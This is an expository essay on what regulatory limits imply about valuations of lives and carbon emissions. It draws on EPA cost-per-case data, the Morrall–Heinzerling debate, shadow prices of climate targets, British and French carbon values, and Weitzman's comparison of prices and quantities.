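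For the 21 products with complete figures, the asbestos ban cost about $530 million and avoided about 201 cancer cases, an average of $2.6 million per case. Two thirds of those cases came from one product, replacement linings for drum brakes, at about $100,000 per case. Transmission parts had the highest cost per case, $500 million, though banning them cost only $200,000 in total. A defender of the ban could therefore correctly quote $2.6 million per case and an opponent $500 million, while the choice of which products to ban implies a threshold of $49 million.

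The EPA's limits on toxic air pollution allow a more direct comparison. For each kind of source, the agency usually considered several limits of increasing strictness. Van Houtven and Cropper list the yearly cost of each option and the cancer cases that would remain. The last two columns below come from subtracting and dividing these figures. Costs are in 1989 dollars.

| Source of pollution | Year of decision | Average cost per case avoided, chosen limit | Cost per further case avoided, next stricter option |
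|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of benzene, existing plants | 1982 | $2.2 million | about $400 million |
| Arsenic from copper smelters | 1986 | $5.4 million | about $780 million |
| Benzene from coke by-product plants | 1989 | $10 million | about $360 million |
| Radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants | 1989 | $50 million | about $910 million |
| Radioactive emissions from underground uranium mines | 1989 | $0.7 million | $2.7 million |

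For the copper smelters, the next step would have cost more than a hundred times as much per case as the step the EPA took. If the EPA stopped there because of cost, we can infer only that its valuation was between $5.4 million and $780 million per case.

### The inconsistency argument

The most famous figures of this kind are averages. In *A Review of the Record* (1986), Morrall, an economist at the White House office that reviews new regulations, the Office of Management and Budget, collected 44 federal rules meant to prevent deaths. Agencies had adopted 26 of them, proposed 10 and rejected 8. Their cost per life saved, in 1984 dollars, runs from $100,000 for collapsible steering columns to $72 billion for a proposed limit on formaldehyde at work. Among the adopted rules, the median was about $2 million and the highest figure was $132 million, for a ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed.

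*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995) covers a much wider range of interventions. It converts 587 estimates from published analyses to costs per year of life saved, so preventing a death counts for more when the person has more years left to live. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing fatal injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

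Many readers concluded that governments value lives inconsistently and could save more of them for the same money. This is the plant manager's reason for moving money from valves to training, applied to whole programs, and accepting it doesn't require deciding what a life is worth. Morrall calculated that $1 billion would save 2,000 lives if spent on safety rules and 27 if spent on rules against cancer.

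But the argument depends on marginal costs, and Morrall had only averages. The steering-column rule saved 1,300 lives a year very cheaply, but once every new car has a collapsible column, spending more on columns saves nobody. Morrall acknowledged that his sum assumed there were more opportunities like the ones in his table, and that he lacked the data to compute marginal costs. He gave the example of a proposed rule on grain dust, which can explode. Most of the lives saved would have been at large export elevators, while most of the cost would have fallen on small country ones. The rule looked reasonable on average, but including the country elevators would have been expensive for what it achieved.

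If the argument does hold at the margin, it also undermines the inference from a limit to a valuation, because the government's spending then implies a different price for each program.

In Morrall's table, all eight rejected rules cost more per life saved than any of the 26 adopted ones. The most expensive adopted rule cost $132 million per life and the cheapest rejected one $142 million. This is probably better evidence that very poor value gets a rule rejected than that anyone was willing to pay $132 million to save a life. A shared cut-off between those two figures would also produce the pattern, but it would be remarkable for agencies with different laws and methods of analysis. Morrall warned that one could not tell from the data how much cost-effectiveness had influenced the decisions.

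### What else the figures contain

In *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argued that much of the spread came from how economists had built the tables. She pointed out that many of the rules at the bottom of Morrall's list had never taken effect. Agencies had rejected several of them because the benefits didn't justify the costs, and critics of regulation then cited them as examples of waste. This objection applies more to how people used the table than to the table itself, since Morrall marked the status of each rule and averaged the rejected ones separately. The rejected rules are useful for inferring valuations, because a refusal on grounds of cost is evidence for an upper bound, which most limits lack.

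Her second objection was to discounting. Morrall discounted lives saved at 10% for each year of delay, and cancers often appear decades after exposure. According to Heinzerling, this reduced the 11.7 lives a year saved by a workplace limit on arsenic to about 0.35, which corresponds to a delay of some 37 years. Morrall's cost for that rule was $92.5 million per life. With the same yearly cost and delay, the figure would be about $17 million at a discount rate of 5%, $8 million at 3%, and $2.8 million without discounting.

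Morrall had already defended discounting future lives. If an analyst discounts costs but not lives, he argued, a rule that saves 100 lives in ten years looks better than an equally expensive rule that saves 99 today, which he thought absurd. Tengs later gave a related reason, known as the Keeler–Cretin paradox. If future lives count in full and money earns interest, it is always better to bank the money and save more lives later, so nobody would ever save any now. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, replied that saving lives may become more expensive over time, and that cancers caused by today's pollution can only be prevented today. She added that lives do not compound as money in a bank does. Donohue (1999), in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, defended discounting in response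 to her earlier article.

Morrall also replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones that he thought more accurate. Heinzerling calculated that without that change and without discounting, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life. Both sets of figures depended on how one weighs future lives and scientific uncertainty, so she didn't claim that hers were true and his false. In *Saving Lives*, Morrall (2003) answered that most of the specific criticisms in the law journals rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He extended the list to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001 and still found that cost-effectiveness varied widely and was again lowest for rules against cancer.

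The two sides were partly answering different questions. Morrall's corrected risk estimates may be the best basis for calculating how many lives a rule saved, which would make his table a better guide to good policy. But the corrections may also make it a worse guide to what officials were willing to pay, because that depends on the risk figures the officials believed. Heinzerling's lower figures are closer to those the agencies had, but they are still averages. As the asbestos ban shows, a rule can seem inexpensive at an average of $2.6 million per case and still include steps that cost twenty times as much.

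The Tengs survey is even weaker evidence of valuations, because it included measures whether or not anyone had adopted them. Heinzerling also found that it listed arsenic controls at glass plants twice, once at $2.3 million per year of life saved and once at $51 million, because two analysts had studied the same measure. Some of the spread that readers attributed to inconsistent regulators therefore came from differences between analysts' estimates.

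A follow-up by Tengs and her supervisor, John Graham, estimated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving money among 185 of the measures. Heinzerling objected that the EPA had never put 79 of the 90 environmental measures into effect, so there was little money to move. Tengs said that she had treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unused, and that experts believed firms were carrying out some of the others voluntarily. Heinzerling doubted that firms would volunteer for such expensive controls. It is hard to judge how much her objection affects the estimate of 60,200. Over half of the extra lives came from medicine, and moving money within the EPA's own programs would save less than 2% of them.

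Aims other than saving lives widen the spread further. *A History of Opposition to Federal Regulation*, by the consultancy Synapse Energy, notes that formaldehyde, at the bottom of Morrall's list, causes few deaths but many painful illnesses. Morrall allowed for this by counting 50 avoided hospital stays or two avoided permanent disabilities as one life. But that works only for benefits that somebody has quantified, and leaves out damage to ecosystems and illnesses that no one has reliably counted. If a rule costs $20 million per life but half of its purpose is to protect a river, the implied value of a life is $10 million.

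*Three Myths about Federal Regulation* (McLaughlin and Mulligan, 2020) lists as a myth the belief that most federal regulations come with estimates of costs or benefits. Any table of costs per life therefore also has a selection problem, because it covers an unusual minority of rules.

Inference is also less necessary now, because American agencies often state a value of a statistical life and multiply it by the number of deaths a rule would prevent, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. An inferred value can then show whether an agency acts on the value it states. Some recent work instead proposes a cut-off for judging regulators, which is not an estimate of what they value. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) updates an estimate of the cost per life saved above which a rule is likely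 to cause more deaths than it prevents, because people who pay for it have less to spend on their own health and safety.

### One agency, several prices

Van Houtven and Cropper's other results avoid several of Heinzerling's objections, because they concern decisions the EPA actually made and use the agency's own, mostly undiscounted, estimates. They still show large differences within one agency.

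Between 1975 and 1989, the EPA reviewed 19 cancer-causing pesticide ingredients used on food crops and banned 96 of the 245 combinations of ingredient and crop. These decisions imply a value of about $52 million per cancer case avoided among workers who apply pesticides, which is close to the asbestos figure but much less precise. The implied value for people who eat the food was never above $100,000 per case.

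EPA officials may have acted as if a farm worker's cancer were five hundred times worse than a shopper's because they didn't trust the estimates for food. That is more plausible than their actually valuing the two so differently. The agency calculated, for example, that macadamia nuts sprayed with the fungicide benomyl caused 200 cancers a year, but it assumed that residues stayed at the legal maximum until someone ate the nuts, when most in fact disappear. If officials privately believed the true number was near zero, their refusal to ban benomyl is weak evidence of how they valued a cancer case. An inferred valuation depends on both what officials wanted and what they believed, and it's impossible to separate the two from their choices alone.

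The limits on toxic air pollution imply a lower value. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to set these limits to protect health, without considering cost, but the agency considered cost anyway. Its decisions up to 1987 imply a value of about $15 million per cancer case. That year a court ruled that the agency could weigh cost only after reducing risk to an acceptable level. For decisions after the ruling, Van Houtven and Cropper found no reliable effect of cost on the choice of limit when the most exposed person's lifetime risk was above 1 in 10,000. Where the risk was lower, the implied value was still about $15 million.

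They report that the implied value for decisions at the higher risks rose to more than $200 million, but this figure isn't a valuation in the same sense as the others. It is the weight on cancer cases divided by the weight on cost, so it becomes enormous when the weight on cost is close to zero, even if nobody has changed their mind about how bad cancer is. Here the increase reflects the court's change to the procedure.

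The EPA's 1989 limit for uranium mines fits neither procedure. It left the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of 3 in 10,000. The next stricter option would have reduced that risk to 1 in 10,000 and avoided another 0.15 cancer cases a year for an extra $400,000 a year, or $2.7 million per case. An agency willing to pay $15 million per case would have chosen that option, and so would one that ignored cost whenever the risk was above 1 in 10,000. In the same year the EPA made phosphorus plants cut their emissions at a cost of $50 million per case avoided. Van Houtven and Cropper's model correctly predicts 91% of the choices of air pollution limits, and the uranium mine limit is presumably among the 9% it gets wrong.

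## The carbon price implied by a warming limit

The Paris temperature limit was a single decision, so economists can't look for a cut-off in a long record of similar choices, as they did with asbestos. They do have detailed models of what the limit costs. These models must include the accumulation of carbon dioxide, which the plant example left out. A tonne emitted today does damage for a very long time and uses up part of the total that the limit allows. A carbon price can charge for the damage, for the part of the total used up, or for both.

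### One model with two multipliers

Sureth, Kalkuhl and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries*, treat cost-benefit analysis and cost-effectiveness analysis as special cases of one model. Let X be emissions in a given year and Z the stock of pollution in the air. People get a yearly benefit B(X) from the activities that cause emissions, and each extra tonne adds less benefit than the last. The stock does yearly damage D(Z). A planner chooses emissions at every date to maximize the sum of B(X) − D(Z) over all future years, discounted at a rate ρ, subject to two conditions:

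dZ/dt = X − δZ and Z ≤ L.

The first condition is that the stock grows with emissions and shrinks as natural processes remove a fraction δ of it each year, and the second is the limit.

Each condition has its own multiplier. The multiplier for the stock, μ, is the cost to the planner, in dollars per tonne, of one more tonne in the air. The multiplier for the limit, λ, is what she would gain, in dollars per tonne per year, by letting the stock exceed the limit by one tonne for one year. By complementary slackness, λ is zero until the stock reaches L.

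Under the best plan, at every date,

B′(X) = μ.

The left side is the benefit people lose by emitting one tonne less, which is the marginal cost of control. μ is therefore the carbon price that would lead everyone to follow the plan. If δ is constant, the price changes over time according to

dμ/dt = (ρ + δ)μ − D′(Z) − λ.

For carbon dioxide we can roughly set δ to zero, because peak warming depends mainly on total emissions and very little on when they occur. Solving the equation then gives a price with two parts:

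μ today = discounted sum of all future D′(Z) + discounted sum of all future λ.

The first sum is the social cost of carbon, and the second is the part of the carbon price due to the limit. If the stock never reaches L, every λ is zero and only the first sum remains, as in cost-benefit analysis. If the analyst sets damage to zero, only the second sum remains, as in cost-effectiveness analysis. When the limit binds and the analyst also counts damage, the carbon price includes both.

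Sureth and colleagues also let δ fall as the stock grows, since oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of emissions as they fill up. The price then starts higher and rises more slowly, because early emissions also weaken nature's ability to remove later ones.

### Why the second part grows at the interest rate

The limit affects the price long before the stock reaches it. λ is zero until then, so the second sum includes only values from after a fixed future date. As that date approaches, the planner discounts those values over fewer years, so the sum grows at exactly the discount rate.

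The same result follows from asking when to make a given cut. Suppose the interest rate is 4.4%, and cutting one more tonne costs $100 this year and will cost $110 next year. If the planner cuts one more tonne now and one fewer next year, total emissions and peak warming stay the same. She spends $100 now and saves $110 next year, which is worth about $105 today, so she should keep making cuts earlier until the gain disappears. If next year's cost were only $102, she should postpone cuts instead. She stops gaining from changes in timing only when the price rises at the interest rate, 4.4% a year. This is the Hotelling rule, which also describes the price of an exhaustible resource such as oil.

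Counting damage weakens the argument for waiting to cut emissions, because a tonne emitted a year earlier does an extra year of damage. The total carbon price therefore grows at less than the interest rate.

*The safe carbon budget* (van der Ploeg, 2018) calculates both parts of the carbon price in a small model with an interest rate of 4.4% and economic growth of 2% a year. The limit is a total of 994 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2015 onwards, which keeps warming below 2°C with a probability of 90%. The social cost of carbon starts at $12 a tonne and grows with the economy, while the part due to the limit starts at $10 and grows at the interest rate. After 49 years, when fossil fuel use ends in the model, the social cost has risen to about $32 and the part due to the limit to about $86. The limit then accounts for nearly three quarters of the price, compared with less than half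 at the start.

These figures depend on the probability as well as the temperature. Van der Ploeg's budget is 1,228 billion tonnes if the world accepts a one in three chance of exceeding 2°C, and 766 billion if it accepts only a 1% chance. A 2°C limit therefore has no shadow price until somebody chooses the probability. The Paris Agreement also mentions 1.5°C. With that limit and the 90% probability, the carbon price starts at $58, of which $46 is due to the limit.

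### Reading the second part as a valuation

With no limit, the best path in this model warms the world by 2.6°C, so a planner who believed the damage estimate would see no reason to stop at 2°C. If she stops there anyway, that suggests she cares about something the estimate omits, and that the second part of the price is the value she places on it.

This inference is better than treating the whole shadow price of a limit as a valuation of all the harm, because it subtracts the harm already counted. It also matches the case of the plant owner who had already counted part of the harm herself. But it depends on all six premises of the argument from limits to valuations, and on the omitted harm having a particular timing.

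Suppose the omitted harm, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, depends only on how hot the world eventually gets. Raising the total carbon budget by one tonne saves $10 in present value. A planner who chose the budget carefully must think that the extra risk at peak warming also has a present cost of $10. Her valuation of this future harm grows at the interest rate only because the harm gets closer.

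Suppose instead that the damage estimate omits harms that are already happening and get worse with each tenth of a degree, such as the loss of species. The planner would be wrong to wait until the peak to count them. The natural correction is to raise the damage estimate until the best path stays within the budget without any limit. In van der Ploeg's model, that requires multiplying damage by 2.8, and the carbon price starts at $34. The omitted harm would then account for $22 of today's price instead of $10, even though the limit and the costs of control are the same. In *The Safe Carbon Budget*, an earlier version of the paper, van der Ploeg (2017) saw some merit in this approach if existing estimates are too low.

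The second part is also a residual, so it depends on which damage estimate the analyst uses. All three prices below keep emissions within the same budget.

| Damage included, as a share of world output per trillion tonnes of carbon in the air | Part due to damage | Part due to the limit | Carbon price in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $16 | $16 |
| 1.9% | $12 | $10 | $22 |
| 5.4% | $34 | $0 | $34 |

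The value supposedly placed on omitted harms falls from $16 to zero as the analyst includes more damage, while the limit stays the same. We could use the middle row as evidence about the people who set the limit only if we knew they had something like the 1.9% estimate in mind.

Damage estimates change a great deal. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents DICE-2023, the latest version of Nordhaus's model, in which damage at any given temperature is almost twice what it was in the 2016 version. At 3°C of warming, damage is 3.1% of world output. Published studies account for 1.6 percentage points, a study of tipping points adds 1 point, and the last half point is Barrage and Nordhaus's own allowance for whatever is missing. In the model, damage rises with the square of warming, so at 2°C it is about 1.4% of output.

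An analyst who adds a 2°C limit to DICE-2023 therefore can't treat the second part of the price as the value of avoiding tipping points, because the model already includes some damage from them. That part could be the value of avoiding harms that the damage estimate leaves out. Barrage and Nordhaus say that the studies they surveyed generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, and that their formula does not capture concerns about thresholds. But their half-point allowance covers some of these omissions, so it is hard to say which harms remain uncounted.

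Sureth and colleagues want the model to include a limit mainly because some possible harms have no reliable probabilities or prices. On that view, the second part of the carbon price is the cost of avoiding harms that the planner cannot value.

### Why the difference between two prices is not the damage

Under a warming limit, subtracting the carbon price without damage from the price with damage may not give the social cost of carbon. In van der Ploeg's model, the price under the limit is $22 with damage and $16 without it, a difference of $6, but the social cost of carbon is $12.

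The subtraction fails because the part of the price due to the limit is different in the two cases. When the price already includes $12 for damage, people emit less, so only another $10 is needed to keep emissions within the limit. When the price leaves out damage, the part due to the limit has to be $16. Including damage therefore adds $12 for damage but lowers the part due to the limit by $6.

A more detailed model, REMIND, shows the same effect on a larger scale. It divides the world into 12 regions, includes more than 50 energy technologies, and tracks the age of existing equipment, so that closing a power plant early has a cost. Its damage estimates come from historical data on how temperature affects economic growth. Researchers do not know how long a hot year's effect on income lasts, so the modelers tested effects lasting 5, 15 and 30 years, as well as a permanent effect.

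In the main set of 80 runs, the median carbon price in 2030, in 2015 dollars, was $115 a tonne when the runs included both climate damage and a 2°C limit, and $61 with the limit alone. World emissions in 2030 were 28 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first case and 33 billion in the second. The price with the limit alone later rose above the price with both, because postponing emissions cuts meant that later cuts had to be steeper.

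The $54 difference again understates the social cost of carbon. If both prices came from one pair of runs with the same emissions budget, including damage in the price would reduce the part due to the limit below $61, so the part due to damage would be above $54. This lower bound is only approximate because the two prices are medians of many runs.

The middle 60% of the runs gave prices between $57 and $63 for the limit alone, and between $85 and $218 with damage included. The first range is narrower because it leaves out damage, the most uncertain quantity, so its narrowness does not show that the limit provides a more reliable valuation. This range widens when the researchers vary future population, income and energy use, because a richer world that uses more energy has to make more expensive cuts to stay below 2°C.

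Whether the limit binds also depends on the damage estimate. If the effect of heat on income is permanent, REMIND gives a social cost of carbon of $201, and the best path without a limit warms the world by only 1.7°C. A planner who believed that estimate would hardly need a 2°C limit. With the damage estimate from the 2016 version of DICE, REMIND gives a social cost of carbon of $11, and the best path without a limit reaches 2.7°C. Nearly all of the carbon price needed to stay below 2°C then comes from the limit.

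### What leaving damage out costs

A planner who uses only a limit will meet it but will start cutting emissions too late. *The welfare properties of climate targets* (Coppens and Venmans, 2025) estimates the cost of this delay.

To measure a loss they need a damage estimate, which they get by working backwards from the limit. They choose the level of damage that makes 2°C in 2100 the best outcome of a cost-benefit analysis, then remove the damage and impose the 2°C limit in its place. They justify this by arguing that any chosen target must in the end rest on a trade-off between damage and the cost of cutting emissions. They therefore assume that a valuation can be inferred from a limit, and their results do not test that assumption.

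The two approaches reach the same temperature in 2100 with different carbon prices and emissions along the way. With damage included, the carbon price starts at $152 a tonne in 2020 and at first grows by 1.6% a year, about half the rate under the Hotelling rule. A temperature limit alone leads to lower prices and higher emissions in the early decades. Under the limit alone, people are better off by the equivalent of $12.8 trillion up to 2050, because they spend less on cutting emissions, and worse off by $17.7 trillion between 2050 and 2100. The net loss of $4.9 trillion is small, about 0.1% of consumption over the century, but Coppens and Venmans find that it becomes much larger if both paths have to reach the same temperature in 2200 instead of 2100.

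For 1.5°C, the loss depends heavily on what the limit restricts. Modelers can cap total emissions, temperature, or radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. They can also let temperature or forcing exceed the limit as long as it comes back down by 2100. The best path in this case peaks at 1.60°C before cooling slightly.

| Form of the 1.5°C limit, with damage left out | Peak warming | Loss up to 2100 |
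|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 1.61°C | $0.7 trillion |
| Temperature, may be exceeded before 2100 | 1.70°C | $12.7 trillion |
| Radiative forcing, may be exceeded before 2100 | 1.73°C | $22.8 trillion |
| Temperature, may never be exceeded | 1.50°C | $23.1 trillion |

The limits that allow a temporary excess do worse because they ignore warming before 2100, which makes it look cheap to emit now and remove carbon dioxide from the air late in the century. The strictest limit also does worse, because it forces emissions down so fast in the 2020s that people have to abandon equipment that still works.

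Including even a poor damage estimate reduces the loss from a temperature limit. When Coppens and Venmans combine the 1.5°C limit in the second row with a milder level of damage that would by itself justify only 2°C, the loss falls from $12.7 trillion to $4 trillion. Analysts who are unsure about damage therefore have a good reason to include some anyway. The size of the reduction still depends on the assumption that the people who chose 1.5°C believed the higher damage that would justify it.

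### Governments that value carbon by target

Some governments use the shadow price of a climate target as their official value for a tonne of carbon dioxide. Britain has done so since 2009, when it stopped using the social cost of carbon. Officials use the value to compare projects such as roads, power stations and insulation programs. It is separate from the carbon prices that companies pay.

The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) defines a carbon value as the "monetary value that society places on one tonne" of emissions, but sets it equal to the marginal cost of meeting the UK's targets. Officials preferred this method because it relies less on uncertain estimates of damage, and because reaching net zero by 2050 is a legal obligation. These are good reasons to use a target-based price, but they don't show that society values a tonne at that price.

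To calculate the carbon value, British officials collected carbon prices from published models in which warming goes only slightly above 1.5°C and returns to it by 2100. The median for 2040 was £326 a tonne in 2020 prices. They assumed that the value grows by 1.5% a year before and after 2040. *Carbon valuation* (2025), a post by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the evidence for new British regulations, lists the values in use as of December 2025 as £273 a tonne for 2025, in 2022 prices, rising to £398 by 2050. Officials also test their results with values 50% higher and lower.

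Other choices would have given different values for the same target. Starting from the £576 that the government's own model produced for 2040 would have made every value 77% higher. The growth rate matters too. The published models have a median of £163 for 2030, half their 2040 figure of £326, whereas working back from £326 at 1.5% a year gives about £281 for 2030. Officials chose the slower growth because Britain plans to cut emissions earlier than the world as a whole, and because many of the necessary investments take a long time.

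The value can be used to compare policies even if it does not measure what avoiding a tonne is worth. Britain limits its total emissions by law, in five-year budgets, so the value can be read as an opportunity cost, as in the Massachusetts case. But the government based it on global costs rather than Britain's own marginal cost, so it only approximates the shadow price of the British limit.

A target-based value is no use for judging the target, though. Suppose the marginal cost of cutting emissions rises in a straight line from zero to £300 per tonne at the target. The average tonne then costs £150 to avoid, and if officials value every tonne avoided at £300, the benefits are twice the costs. The ratio would be the same if the target were half as strict or, as long as the line continued, twice as strict. Every target passes this test because the value rises with the target.

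The British government plans to review its carbon values every five years, in line with its carbon budgets. Evans (2026) reports in *Q&A*, for the website Carbon Brief, that in June 2026 the government published draft legislation to reduce emissions to 87% below 1990 levels by 2040.

France raised its value in March 2025 for a similar reason. A commission led by the economist Alain Quinet increased the figure for 2025 from €187 to €256 a tonne, in 2023 prices. OFCE (2025), an economic research center in Paris, explains that the draft national climate strategy had tightened the 2030 emissions target from 40% to 50% below 1990 levels. In the commission's report, published by the public body France Stratégie (2025), the value then rises at the official discount rate of 3.2% a year, to €300 in 2030, €563 in 2050 and €771 in 2060. Unlike Britain's series, it follows the Hotelling rule until 2060,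 after which it stays constant.

De La Brosse (2025) reported the new figure in La Croix under the headline *Climat, une tonne de CO2 évitée rapporte 256€ à la société* ("a tonne of CO2 avoided brings society €256"). France Stratégie's *The new trajectory for the value of climate action* explains that a more ambitious target raises the value because low-carbon solutions generally cost more than the ones they replace. The 37% increase did not come from any new finding about floods or heat waves.

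For comparison, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimates the social cost of carbon at $185 a tonne, 3.6 times the US government's figure at the time, after updating the climate science, the damage estimates and the discounting. The 90% range, $44 to $413, includes both the British and the French values for 2025, so the damage estimates can't show that either government has set its target too high or too low.

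The French figure could be a valuation only if the government expected roughly that price when it tightened the target. The commission's calculation can't show that, because the commission took the new target from the draft strategy as given.

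## Limits and prices when costs differ from expectations

The British and French carbon values rest on forecasts of what it will cost to cut emissions decades from now, and those forecasts may be badly wrong. As long as the forecast holds, a government can set a limit or charge the matching price and get the same result. But if costs change, the two can lead to very different decisions, because a limit holds harm constant and lets the price change, while a fixed price lets harm change.

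### The plant when the cost estimate is wrong

At the plant with a risk ceiling of 1 in 10,000, safety was expected to cost $100/p a year. At that cost, a planner who valued avoiding a disaster at $10 billion would have chosen the same risk. Suppose safety turns out to cost a hundred times more, $10,000/p.

Under the ceiling, the plant now spends $100 million a year. The shadow price is 10,000/L², or $1 trillion per disaster, which is $1 billion per life. The planner still values a disaster at $10 billion, so she accepts a risk of √(10,000 ÷ 10 billion), or 1 in 1,000. She spends $10 million a year, and her last bit of safety still costs $10 million per life.

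Suppose safety costs a hundred times less than expected, $1/p a year. The plant meets the ceiling for $10,000 a year and has no reason to do more, although reducing the risk slightly further would cost only $100,000 per life saved. The planner reduces the risk to 1 in 100,000, which costs $100,000 a year. The extra $90,000 prevents 0.09 deaths a year on average, at an average cost of $1 million per life saved.

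By her valuation, the ceiling is a costly mistake in both cases. When safety is expensive, safety spending plus the expected loss totals $101 million a year under the ceiling and $20 million under her plan. When safety is cheap, the totals are $1.01 million and $200,000.

An observer who saw the plant operate only at the expected cost could not have distinguished the rule from the valuation. They are easy to distinguish once the cost turns out to be different, but the $1 trillion is evidence about the regulator only if she sees the new figures and still refuses to relax the ceiling. Otherwise it reflects only an unexpected engineering cost.

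### Weitzman's criterion

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out whether a planner does better by setting a price or a quantity when she has to choose before she knows the costs and can't revise her choice for a while. Weitzman thought most economists vaguely preferred prices, with little support from their own theory. Finding the right price takes exactly the same information as finding the right quantity, and if the planner could revise either one continuously, the choice between them wouldn't matter.

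Let q be the amount of harm prevented, and let q* be the amount that looks best in advance. Near q*, Weitzman treats the marginal curves as straight lines. In slightly simpler notation than his:

marginal cost = P + α + m(q − q*)

marginal benefit = P − d(q − q*)

P is the price at which the marginal cost and marginal benefit lines are expected to cross. α is the error in the planner's cost estimate, with mean zero and variance σ². With each further unit of harm prevented, marginal cost rises by the slope m and marginal benefit falls by the slope d. The slope d is also how much marginal damage rises with each further unit of harm.

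Under a limit, firms prevent q* whatever α turns out to be. Under a price of P, they prevent harm until their marginal cost equals P, so they change the amount by −α/m. The best amount is where the actual lines cross, which requires a change of −α/(m + d). Firms therefore adjust too little under the limit and too much under the price.

To compare them, add up marginal benefit minus marginal cost over the units between q* and the amount firms choose under the price. The sum is α²(m − d)/(2m²). Since the average of α² is σ², the expected advantage of the price over the limit is

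Δ = σ²(m − d) / (2m²).

The price is better if Δ is positive, and the limit is better if Δ is negative. The sign depends only on whether marginal cost or marginal damage is steeper. When the slopes are equal, the best adjustment is half of what the price produces, so the two instruments do equally badly.

Suppose the price P is $100 and marginal cost rises by m = $2 with each unit prevented. Marginal cost then turns out to be $40 higher than expected, so firms facing the price prevent 20 fewer units. If marginal damage rises by $8 per unit, the best response is to prevent only 4 fewer. The loss compared with that response is $1,280 under the price and $80 under the limit. If marginal damage rises by only $0.50 per unit, the best response is to prevent 16 fewer, and the loss is $20 under the price and $320 under the limit.

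Steep marginal damage favors a limit because a few extra units soon do more damage than they save in costs, so a fixed quantity stays nearly right even when costs differ from expectations. Weitzman's examples include pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and a factory system that needs a specialized ball bearing. Too few bearings leave machines and workers down the line idle, while surplus bearings sit in storage. A nearly flat marginal cost curve also favors a limit, because a small error about costs then causes a huge change in what firms do at a given price. Uncertainty about the harm itself drops out of the formula if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, because neither instrument lets firms respond to it.

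The formula is an approximation for small errors, so it can't be relied on for a hundredfold change in costs. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* (1984) replaces the straight lines with curves estimated from data. It also lets errors multiply the cost curve, as they do at the plant, whereas earlier work added them. The planner doesn't need the approximation, because she values every disaster at $10 billion. For her d is therefore zero, and a price gives the best result however wrong the cost estimate was.

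A government that chooses a limit for Weitzman's reason believes that marginal damage rises steeply near it. The choice is therefore better evidence of how sharply the government's valuation changes near the limit than of how high that valuation is. If the government chose well, the shadow price it expected still equals its marginal valuation at the limit, but the more steeply marginal damage rises, the narrower the range over which that valuation holds. Governments also choose limits for other reasons, such as ease of inspection. Weitzman notes that inspectors can hardly measure seepage from an open-pit mine but can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

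### A fixed carbon budget makes the price uncertain

For carbon dioxide, the comparison of slopes depends on the length of the period considered. One year's emissions barely change the total in the air, so the damage per tonne is almost the same whether that year's emissions are high or low, which favors a price. Over decades the total changes a great deal, so the case for a limit is stronger if damage rises sharply beyond some level of warming.

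Governments have mostly stated their aims as limits. In *The Cost-Efficiency Carbon Pricing Puzzle*, Gollier (2021) points out that they did so without knowing what the technology to meet them would cost. He models a European Union that is allowed to emit about 40 billion tonnes between 2021 and 2050, instead of the 133 billion expected without new policies. A planner sets a carbon price for the first fifteen years before she knows how fast the economy will grow, how cheap clean technology will become, or whether later negotiations will change the budget. She then learns all of this and must make whatever cuts the budget still requires.

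The best price for the first period is about $75 a tonne, and the expected price for the second is $132, which is growth of 3.76% a year. The growth rate has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. The second-period price would be about $189 if growth were one standard deviation higher, and about $92 if it were one lower.

Gollier took his measure of technological uncertainty from 374 published estimates of the 2030 carbon price under a common climate target. One standard deviation in these estimates corresponds to a factor of more than three. If technology disappoints, a planner who weighs damage against cost can let emissions rise somewhat, which keeps the price lower. With a fixed budget she can't, so the price has to rise enough to keep emissions within it. In a column on the same work, Gollier says that great advances in green technology could bring the carbon price down to zero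 and ruin entrepreneurs who had bet on a high one.

This risk also changes the Hotelling rule. The expected price grows much faster than the model's interest rate of about 1%, because cutting emissions early is a risky investment. It saves the most money when the economy booms and later cuts become expensive, which is when people need the money least. Investors therefore require a higher return, which the faster expected price growth provides.

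If Europe's carbon price reached $189, that would not mean the governments that set the budget valued a tonne at $189. At most, it would mean they preferred that budget to a looser one, given the range of prices they thought possible. Because the price was so uncertain, even a careful government could not have matched the budget to the price that emerged.

### Limits that give way at a price

A safety valve lets firms exceed a limit if they pay a stated price for each unit of excess. Roberts and Spence's *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (1976) proposed a fuller version for pollution, in which the regulator issues tradable licenses that add up to the limit. Firms pay a penalty for each unit they emit beyond their licenses and receive a smaller subsidy for each license they don't use.

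The market price of a license then stays between the subsidy and the penalty, because nobody would pay more than the penalty to buy one or accept less than the subsidy to sell one. If control costs turn out roughly as expected, total emissions equal the number of licenses. If control is very expensive, firms pay the penalty and emit more. If it is very cheap, they emit less and collect the subsidy.

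If costs differ from expectations, the shadow price at the plant can rise above the penalty, and the plant then exceeds the ceiling. Suppose the penalty is $50 billion per disaster for risk above 1 in 10,000, and the subsidy is $2 billion per disaster for reducing risk below that level. These rates match the valuation of one of the planners compared earlier, and like her, the plant keeps its risk at 1 in 10,000 unless costs change more than fivefold.

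If safety costs a hundred times more than expected, the plant lets the risk rise to about 1 in 2,200. It spends $22 million a year on safety and pays $17 million in penalties, instead of spending $100 million to stay at the ceiling. If safety costs a hundred times less, the subsidy leads the plant to reduce the risk to about 1 in 45,000. The planner would choose the same risks in both cases, so a planner whose marginal damage jumps at a limit can implement her valuation exactly with that limit and two prices.

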